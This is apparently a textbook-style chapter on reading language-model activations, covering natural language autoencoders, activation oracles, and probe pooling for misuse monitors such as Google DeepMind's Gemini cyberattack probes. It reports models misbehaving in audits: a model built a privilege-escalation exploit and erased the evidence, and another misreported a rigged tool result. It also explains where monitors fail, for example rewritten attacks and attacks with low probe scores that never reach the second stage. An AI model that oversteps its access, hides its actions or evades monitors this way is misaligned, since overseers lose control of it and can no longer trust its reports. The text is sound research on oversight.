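A lens could match the model's final prediction by using information that the model itself does not use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues removed from the model's activations the directions that most affected the lens's output. These directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further, as a lens fitted to Vicuna directly.

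### Answers to questions

A list of tokens can't easily express a claim such as "the assistant will talk like a pirate". In *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), a second language model, the decoder, answers questions about the activations of the first. To create a training example, Pan and colleagues put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" in front of a question about the colour of the sky. They saved the target model's activations and paired them with the question "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate". The decoder starts as a copy of the target model. It receives the activations in place of ordinary token vectors, followed by the question, and training minimises

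loss = −log p(answer | activations, question)

This loss is the same kind that a logistic probe uses, with a sentence as the label. Another language model wrote the 16,732 examples in the dataset.

The activation at the word "pirate" reveals the answer, so a decoder could learn just to repeat words from the instruction. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes gave the decoder only the activations from the question about the sky. These contained some information about the pirate, which attention had carried over from the instruction.

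In one test, the decoder had to uncover hidden instructions from the activations of the user's message alone. It scored 10.8 percentage points higher than GPT-4, which received both the message and the model's reply. On questions about a named subject, it was 32 points more accurate than linear probes on average.

Activation oracles, which appeared in December 2025, extend this training to more tasks. They also learn to answer yes-or-no questions about a text and to predict the words before or after the activation, a task that requires no labelling. In one test, researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. When asked for the word, an oracle could recover it from the model's activations, even though the oracle had learned only from the model as it was before this training.

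The decoder's flexibility makes its answers harder to interpret. Suppose an activation contains traces of "dusk" and "moth", but the network has not yet computed that the bat is an animal. A linear probe can add up these traces, but a full language model can draw much longer inferences from them. It could answer "an animal", which is correct for the sentence, even though the network has not yet reached that result.

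The wording of the question also matters. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording could shift scores by 10% in either direction. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an irrelevant story about memorable brand names. They used a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

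### Natural language autoencoders

The main method in that paper, which comes from Anthropic, needs neither questions nor labelled answers. It uses two more copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and returns an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training minimises the average of

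loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The idea is that if one can rebuild the activation from a text, the text must contain much of the activation's information. The usual score for the reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained, which is the R² from earlier sections applied to a whole vector.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the original activation as its label. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the loss as its reward, because it chooses discrete words and backpropagation can't pass through that choice. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and the verbaliser writes two descriptions. The reconstructor turns one into (0.8, 0.6) and the other into (0.6, 0.8). The losses are 0.4 and 0.8, so the rewards are −0.4 and −0.8. The first reward is above the average of −0.6, so training makes descriptions like the first more likely and descriptions like the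 second less likely.

This loss does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Each summary describes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. During reinforcement learning, a penalty also discourages large changes in the verbaliser's writing. After the warm start alone, the reconstruction explains about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and further training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The target model stays frozen, so g = 0, as with a probe.

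### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation with a Russian reply, the explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" in the user's message, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not prevent the Russian reply. The explanations for four more conversations, each with a different language, showed the same early references. This led the auditors to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated responses. This is probably the audit's best result, because the auditors could check the conclusion without relying on the explanations.

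In another test, the auditors rigged a tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that Opus had computed 491 before using the tool. Attribution graphs, which trace how internal features affect an output, supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token with the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model registered the mismatch, not that it planned to deceive.

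The researchers also looked for signs that Opus recognised tests without saying so. They read explanations for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if any explanation referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of these ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Among 50 ordinary coding conversations, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. The share of responses counted as aware rose when the researchers pushed activations towards a direction for test awareness and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

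These changes suggest that the measure responds to something relevant, but nobody knows the true rate. In an evaluation that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer responses than were flagged based on the model's own words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare evaluations or conditions.

They also tested whether the explanations relate to what the model does next. Opus normally completed a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to replace "rabbit" with "mouse", with matching changes throughout, then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the addition was large enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the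 completions were odd.

### Identifying an activation or describing it

The explanations contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. The researchers could only check claims about the text, but an auditor usually cares more about claims that can't be checked against it, such as what the model intends.

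At least some of the information in a verbaliser's explanations seems to come from the activation rather than the nearby text. Models with secret words are a good test of this because they never write the word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers to twelve such models without retraining, and the explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbaliser might have guessed the word from the model's hints, but Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found it far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else, before the model had written any hints in that turn.

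Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Reconstructing an activation accurately from text is evidence only that the text identifies it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* therefore judges an explanation's faithfulness by checking whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it.

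In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that reconstruction can't guarantee a readable explanation. For example, a verbaliser could write "Russian" wherever it would have written "Spanish", and vice versa. If the reconstructor undoes the swap before it rebuilds the activation, every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reading the text gets the wrong language.

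The warm start makes such a code less likely, but it can also introduce errors. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who gave a verbaliser implausible descriptions to imitate during the warm start. The resulting verbaliser explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, but an LLM judge rated 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6%.

### The test on 96 conversations

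Denamganaï then measured how much the explanations help someone tell true claims from false ones. A language model wrote short true accounts of each of 96 real conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, along with up to eight false versions of each account. Each false version changed one or two claims, for example by turning a story about "reality-shifting" into one about time travel. An LLM judge then had to pick out the true account using either the transcript or the explanation of a single activation from the end of the conversation.

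The score is an AUROC averaged over conversations, so guessing gives 0.5. But a judge might find the true account without any evidence, perhaps because all the rivals sound slightly odd. Denamganaï therefore ran each test again with evidence from the wrong conversation and used the result as a floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For the explanations, this is (0.615 − 0.563)/(1 − 0.563), or about 12%. The table also includes a linear probe that predicts a numerical summary of the transcript from the activation. The last column gives the gain after rewording the true account so that its wording was no longer a clue.

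| Evidence | Finding the right conversation | Finding the true account | Floor | Gain | Gain after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Explanation | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Activation, through a linear probe | 0.857 | 0.658 | 0.586 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The explanations usually contained enough information to identify the conversation but rarely enough to determine a specific detail, much as one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument. On a second model, Gemma-3-12B, the gain from explanations was about 25%, compared with 19% from an activation oracle's answers. The gain from the logit lens was at most 7% on either model.

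Several features of the test favour the transcript. By design, every claim can be settled from the transcript, and a filter removed rivals that a language model had not rejected when reading it. A single activation may also lack the details, which is consistent with the probe's small gain. If so, even a perfect verbaliser would have scored badly. Denamganaï also notes that the study used one released autoencoder per model and one explanation per conversation. The oracle received only the request "Describe this text.", which was not one of its training questions, and it had not been trained on activations from the layer that the autoencoder reads.

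A second experiment tested whether a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript doesn't show. Denamganaï checked this by running each question again without the hint. A linear probe could distinguish answers the hint had changed from those it hadn't, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 on Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 on Gemma. Yet none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no monitor that read them gained more than 8%. This result is more damaging than the first experiment's because the probe showed that the information was in the activation. However, the experiment covered only one task and one token position, so explanations of other tokens might have mentioned a hint.

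### Evidence that explanations add something

Bazzani and Mossing report a more favourable result, though Mossing also worked on the original method. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 phrasings, Qwen was more accurate when given explanations of its own activations than when given the document. Activations can contain results that a weak reader fails to work out from the text, although they add no information about the document. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so explanations probably help most when the available reader is no more capable than the model under study.

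They also reduced false claims by adding a second reward for the last 50 training steps, when an LLM judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones. Applying a similar penalty throughout training had made the text vague instead. For a passage that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary verbaliser produced false links to Berkeley and Loyola, while the one penalised throughout training produced only "likely university setting".

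When training continued without this reward, the explanations became less useful on mathematics problems and on dating books after an early peak, even though reconstruction kept improving. These results, from researchers who are trying to make the method work, support Šekrst and Geld's point.

According to Bazzani and Mossing, auditors now commonly use these explanations before a model is released. In one case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview built an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. The actions were visible without any readout, but the explanations added a claim about motive, which is the hardest kind of claim to check.

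### Compared with a probe

In the language-switching case, these methods revealed something a probe would probably have missed, because nobody would have thought to collect labels for whether Opus was treating an English speaker as Russian. With the hints, however, a probe fitted to the right question found information that more than a thousand explanations had left out. An omission from an explanation is weak evidence that the activation lacks that information, because the verbaliser is trained to include whatever helps most with reconstruction.

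Anyone with labelled examples can also measure a probe's error rates. An explanation needs another reader to turn it into a verdict, and that reader makes mistakes too. Explanations are slow to produce, at about 500 tokens each, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. An activation oracle is a compromise, since an auditor can ask a new question without collecting labels, but the question may suggest an answer.

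It therefore makes sense to use explanations to find a question and a probe to answer it. An auditor could read explanations for a few passages, pick out a recurring theme, then label examples and fit a probe for it. The labels should come from a source other than the explanations, such as a second run with the suspected cause removed, or the probe will learn to reproduce the verbaliser's mistakes.

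## From token scores to a decision about a whole text

The bat probe read one activation, at the full stop, and returned one score. A probe that checks conversations for dangerous requests returns a score for every token, and a conversation can run to a million tokens. The developer has to use those scores to make a single decision about whether to let the model answer. Pooling combines the token scores into one number. It takes little arithmetic, but the same kind of probe can miss nearly every attack under one pooling rule and very few under another.

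### Pooling rules

Write s_j for the raw score at token j. The table gives five common rules for a text of n tokens.

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_n) / n |
| Maximum | the largest s_j |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest value of (s_(t−w+1) + … + s_t) / w, over all windows of w adjacent tokens |
| Exponential moving average | the largest E_j, where E_j = α · s_j + (1 − α) · E_(j−1) and E_0 = 0 |
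| Attention weighting | Σ exp(a_j) · v_j / Σ exp(a_j) |

The moving average is a running score in which older tokens count for less. With α = 0.5, the newest token has a weight of a half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, adopted it because dangerous content can be a tiny part of a long input, and noise then obscures it in a plain mean. The maximum of rolling means comes from McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

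Attention weighting uses two learned vectors, q and v. The value a_j = q · h_j determines how much token j counts, and v_j = v · h_j replaces s_j. Most designs use several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results.

One can also use only the last token's score. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), where no text was longer than 512 tokens, this gave an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the maximum and 0.85 for the mean. In a short text, attention can probably carry most of the relevant information to the final position. The other rules become important when texts are long.

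### A short signal in a long text

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and is flagged if its overall score is above 0. Ten adjacent tokens, where the user asks for something dangerous, score +5, and the other 990 score −1. The mean over all tokens is (10 × 5 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, so using the mean as the overall score would leave the text unflagged. The highest-scoring ten-token window averages 5, so using the maximum of the rolling means would flag it.

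The table also includes a text of a million tokens with the same ten high scores, and a text of 1,000 tokens where one token scores +5 by accident. For attention weighting, a_j is 5 for the high-scoring tokens and 0 for the rest, so each high-scoring token gets about 148 times the weight of any other token. The high scores come well after the start of each text.

| Rule | Ten high tokens in 1,000 | Ten high tokens in 1,000,000 | One high token in 1,000 |
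|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Attention weighting | 2.60 | −0.99 | −0.22 |
| Exponential moving average, α = 0.5 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 2.00 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means, w = 10 | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |

Attention weighting works on the short text but fails on the long one, because a million ordinary tokens outweigh ten important ones even when each important token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. The maximum and the moving average catch the request at any length, but they also flag the accident. McKenzie and colleagues observed such an accident when their probe for high-stakes situations reacted to a sentence about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit.

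Only the rolling mean classifies all three texts correctly, but the example favors it. If the ten high tokens were scattered, no window would contain more than one of them, and the rolling-mean score would again be −0.40.

### False alarms in long texts

Taking a maximum gives a long text more chances to exceed the threshold. If each harmless token does so by accident with probability p, and the tokens are independent, then

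P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a text of a million tokens has a 63% chance. Lowering the latter to 1% would require a p of about one in a hundred million. Real tokens aren't independent, since neighbouring tokens share most of their context and accidental high scores tend to cluster. The true chance for the million-token text would therefore be lower than 63%, but it would still grow with length.

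The safest way to set a threshold is to count false alarms per conversation, on conversations as long as those the probe will monitor. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that their probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, because one false alarm can interrupt a whole session. The probe is a small recurrent network, which works like a moving average that learns how much of its running state to replace at each token. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest about a million tokens, it flagged 0.56%, while a probe with attention weighting flagged 1.62%. Both figures are well below 5%, probably because the validation conversations were deliberately difficult.

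### Pooling during training

A pooling rule can also be part of the loss. If the loss depends on the maximum token score, only the highest-scoring token in each text affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues (2025) warn in *Constitutional Classifiers* that this can make training unstable. They combined this loss with a separate loss for every token and changed the balance between the two during training.

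Computing a separate loss for each token also causes trouble, because the label usually describes the whole text. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns dangerous. The paragraph appears once with label 1 and once with label 0, so the loss pushes its score towards 0.5. To avoid this, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages the raw scores over 16 tokens and weights the loss at each position by the exponential of its averaged score. A position at +3 then counts about 400 times as much as one at −3, so a low score on the opening paragraph of the dangerous conversation adds almost nothing to the loss. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average, so only one number needs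 to be stored between tokens.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, has the most direct comparison of pooling rules on very long texts. Its probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they read users' prompts to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, not its answers. Such requests are hard to detect because a request to break into a system can look much like a request to test or repair one.

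Security experts collected and labelled the short attack prompts and a set of "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The training data had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks (each under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 short everyday prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks.

The test data deliberately differed from the training data. It included everyday coding prompts padded with public code to more than 900,000 tokens on average, and attacks hidden at various places in similarly long prompts. Neither kind was used to train the probes or choose thresholds. Other test sets contained conversations that became malicious over several turns, attacks altered by known methods for getting past safeguards, and attacks that a language model had rewritten to look innocent. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

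All the probes read one layer from the middle of the network. Apart from the linear baselines, the main designs first pass each activation through a small network with two layers of 100 units, so they aren't strictly linear probes. Kramár and colleagues trained every design in the main comparison from 100 random starting points, called seeds, and kept the seed with the lowest validation error for each design. The choice of seed mattered less than the choice of design. Using the best seed instead of a typical one lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points in the median design, while typical seeds of the best and worst mainstream designs differed by about 4 points.

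**The weighted error.** To compare designs on one scale, Kramár and colleagues combine nine error rates. False positives on everyday prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false positives on hard negatives 2, since nearly all real traffic is harmless and a monitor that keeps interrupting it is unusable. The published totals match this formula:

weighted error = (50A + 2B + 5C) / 57

A is the average false positive rate on everyday prompts, short and long. B is the same rate averaged over the two sets of hard negatives, and C is the average share of attacks missed across the five attack sets. For the selected design, A is about 1.0%, B is 9.1% and C is 16.5%, which gives a weighted error of 2.6%. The weighted error is not the share of prompts that the probe gets wrong. A monitor that never flagged anything would miss every attack and still have a weighted error of only 8.8%.

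### Results on long prompts

The selected design combines two of the rules above. It computes an attention-weighted average within every ten-token window, for each of ten heads, and takes the largest result. The table compares this design with others and with language models that Kramár and colleagues prompted to classify the same text.

| Readout | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
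|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention weighting | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Maximum in each head | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention within rolling windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention weighting, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
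| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |

The first two rows show the effect of pooling most clearly, because both probes were trained the same way, using averaged scores. Switching to a moving average at test time cut the share of missed long attacks from 99% to under 2%, but raised false positives on long prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%. Its weighted error was only slightly lower than that of a classifier that never flags anything.

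This result may understate how well linear probes can perform. On a set of public classification tasks, the linear probe from the same training setup had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.95. Kramár and colleagues think the setup suited larger probes. That could explain some of the gap in overall error, but even a better-fitted linear probe would lose a short signal in an average over 900,000 tokens.

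Attention weighting failed on long prompts in the way the worked example would suggest. Kramár and colleagues show that a program can update it one token at a time:

new average = old average + β · (v_j − old average)

Here β is the newest token's share of all the attention weight so far. This is the moving average with α replaced by β, which tends to shrink as the text grows. After 900,000 tokens, an attack needs an enormous attention weight to shift the total. Limiting attention to ten tokens at a time prevents this.

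Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, and gave the lowest error of any probe. But the saved activations no longer fit in the training hardware's memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The selected design came close to that error after training on short prompts alone.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, started from attention weighting and tried about 2,500 designs. It arrived on its own at a design that takes maxima. The search used some long prompts for feedback, so this design's good result on long prompts is a little less surprising than the selected design's.

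### Compared with prompted models

In the main results of Kramár and colleagues, the selected probe had a lower weighted error than Flash Lite but a higher one than the two larger models, Flash and Pro. It missed fewer long attacks than any of the three. Kramár and colleagues write in one caption that their probes perform better than language models, but the weighted errors don't support this for Flash and Pro.

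The ranking depends on how each type of error is weighted. With a weight of 1 for missed attacks instead of 5, the selected probe has an error of 0.88%, Pro 0.94% and Flash 1.32%. The probe gains because its threshold can be adjusted to the new weights, while a prompted model returns only a verdict. But at the new threshold, the probe missed 70% of the attacks rewritten by a language model.

The difference in compute is much clearer. A prompted model took more than 10,000 times as much compute as a probe, because Gemini already computes the activations to answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

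Using a probe in a working system can also cause delays that a count of operations leaves out. Alfano and colleagues tested a server with 64 simultaneous users that held back each token until its probe score arrived. The server produced 4.8% less text when the probe shared a processor with the model, and 0.6% less when the probe ran on an extra processor.

Their study is also more favourable to probes on accuracy. They divided conversations into short chunks and labelled each one. At the same limit on false positives in validation, the probe found 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a prompted language model, found 72.7%. But the probe had trained on about a million chunks labelled by the same procedure as the test set, so it had learned that procedure's boundary between harmful and harmless chunks. On isolated requests from a public test, the three prompted models did better than the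 probe at low false positive rates.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A developer doesn't have to choose between a cheap readout and a more accurate one. Kramár and colleagues combine them using two thresholds, t₀ and t₁:

| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| At or below t₀ | harmless |
| Between t₀ and t₁ | ask the language model |
| At or above t₁ | attack |

To find good thresholds, they start by sending every prompt to the language model, then hand prompts over to the probe from both ends of the score range. The probe labels the lowest-scoring prompts "harmless" and the highest-scoring ones "attack". Each handover saves a call to the model and changes the error by an amount they can measure on labelled data. Always choosing the handover, from either end, with the best change in error per call saved gives the lowest error for any given number of calls. For some numbers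 of calls, this means choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, but reaching the lowest error overall never requires random choice. This helps security because an attacker could resubmit a prompt to a randomised system until it got through.

Passing 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. If those prompts had been chosen at random, the expected error would have been 0.92 × 2.64 + 0.08 × 2.04 = 2.59%, barely below the probe's 2.64%. The benefit comes from choosing the prompts with intermediate probe scores, and from the two readouts making different mistakes. Suppose a language model is wrong on 2% of prompts of every kind, while a probe is wrong on 0.5% of the prompts with extreme scores and 25% of the 8% in between. The probe alone has an error of 2.46%, but the combination has an error of 0.92 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 2 = 0.62%. The probe is more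 accurate than the language model on prompts with extreme scores, so sending every prompt to the language model would raise the error to 2%.

The reported cost of the combination is harder to pin down. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write the cost of a two-stage system as

total cost = cost of stage one + f · cost of stage two

where f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second stage. With a nearly free probe and f = 8%, the total should be about a twelfth of the cost of running Flash on everything. Kramár and colleagues report a fiftieth. An appendix puts the share passed on at about 3% instead of 8%, which would fit better, and the prompts passed on may also have been shorter than average. The saving is large in any case.

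McKenzie and colleagues had earlier used a similar rule, averaging the two scores in uncertain cases. This improved the results even when the language model was less accurate than their probe.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which uses only one threshold at the first stage. A linear probe passes every exchange that scores above the threshold to a language model trained as a classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of the two models' scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. Because the probe can't refuse anything alone, its threshold can be low enough to catch most attacks without bothering many users. But Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that an attack with a low probe score never reaches the second stage. The same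 is true of prompts below t₀ in DeepMind's version.

### Error bars and remaining failures

The 95% intervals in the Gemini study are wide, and most of them overlap along the curve of cost against error. Kramár and colleagues therefore advise caution about ranking the methods. They also drew that curve by trying many thresholds on the test data, so its lowest point is probably somewhat too optimistic. The combination plausibly beats Flash alone, but the study doesn't firmly establish this.

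The intervals also measure different things. For a probe, they show how much the result might change with another 100 seeds. A prompted model has no seeds, so its interval reflects only the limited number of test prompts. That limit causes error for probes too, and some of the test sets seem to be small. The false positive rates for harmless multi-turn security conversations are all multiples of 1.64%, which suggests that only 61 such conversations were tested.

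The evidence that the new pooling rules beat the old ones is much stronger. Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled the seeds and picked the best each time. The selected design beat both linear baselines in every resample and ordinary attention weighting in more than 99% of them. It beat AlphaEvolve's design in 51%, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either of those two.

Long prompts were only one of the problems. The selected probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten, while prompted Flash missed 14% and 21%. Better pooling can't help when every token in an attack has a low score. Training included only 41 multi-turn examples, so more data might well reduce the 26% miss rate, but Kramár and colleagues don't expect their methods to do much against attackers who adapt to the monitor. Google nevertheless used the findings to deploy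 probes on Gemini.

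## What a successful probe does and does not show

Google can use a probe to stop attacks without knowing whether Gemini itself makes any use of the information the probe reads. Someone who wants to explain Gemini's behaviour does need to know. People cite good probe scores in support of four different claims:

- The activation contains the information.
- The information is easy to extract.
- The network uses it.
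- The probe will also find it in new data.

A good score on held-out examples from the same source as the training data shows that the activations contain the information the probe was trained to predict. If the probe is simple, the score also suggests that the information is easy to extract. The score is only weak evidence that the network uses the information, and it can be badly misleading about how the probe will perform on data from other sources.

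### Presence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the average number of bits by which an activation reduces uncertainty about the label. A probe gives a lower bound:

information ≥ H(Y) − average loss on test examples

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label without the activation, and the loss is the logistic loss with logarithms to base 2. In the table of ten bat sentences, 40% of the labels are positive, so H(Y) is 0.97 bits. The probe's average loss is 0.59 bits, so the activation carries at least 0.38 bits of information about the label. A probe with a lower loss would give a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the best-performing probe one can find, however complicated.

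They also proved that for many properties, the total information in the activations is known in advance. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. If no two sentences give BERT exactly the same activations, someone with unlimited computing power could reconstruct the sentence from them. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same would be true of an untrained network that kept sentences distinct, so the presence of grammatical information is not in itself evidence that BERT has learned any grammar.

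It is more useful to compare the probe with one that receives a simpler source of information. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A probe that received only the identity of the word left 0.64 bits, one that received fastText (a fixed vector for each word, regardless of context) left 0.39, and one that received BERT's activation left 0.23. BERT's activation therefore removed 0.16 bits more than fastText, about 4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. Since BERT's activations also determine the word, they can't contain less information than fastText, so the apparent losses come from imperfect probes.

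### Control tasks

A probe may be accurate because it learned the task itself, rather than because the activations encode the property. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can learn by itself. They picked one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each distinct word and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, so "bat" might always be an adverb. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

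The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. The two nonlinear probes each have one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it could memorise nearly all the random ones. Its success is therefore poor evidence about how ELMo organises grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced this problem more reliably than dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity.

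Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because word identity is easier to read there.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, low selectivity leaves the source of a probe's success undecided. It doesn't show that information is missing. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help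 predict random labels. They can in this task, because the random tag depends only on the word, and the activation contains the word's identity.

A control is most useful when it tests for a shortcut that the probe could plausibly use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would let it solve a task when copied into a run without that reasoning. Activations from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe might have been relying only on position. To test this, the paper shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and fitted control probes to the shuffled labels. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the controls, by 0.28 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position.

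### Description length

Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that gave good selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid this search by measuring how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small block without any help from the activations. Both then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They repeat this with larger and larger blocks:

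codelength = t · log₂K − Σ log₂ p(label)

Here t is the size of the first block, K is the number of categories, and p is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct label. The sum runs over all labels after the first block.

A probe trained on 600 labelled bat sentences might eventually give every correct label a probability of 0.9, which takes 0.152 bits per label. If it gives both labels equal probability for the first 20 sentences, at 1 bit each, and then reaches this level, the total is 20 + 580 × 0.152 = 108 bits. If it does so for the first 300, the total is 346 bits, even though its final accuracy is the same.

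Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 contains word vectors without context. Codelengths are in kilobits. Sending the labels without activations or a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
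| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. That makes sense because only real tags can depend on context. But the random tags took many more bits to encode, because the probe needed far more examples to learn them. For eight of the ten probe designs, accuracy at this layer ranked the tasks in the wrong order, while codelength ranked them correctly for all ten.

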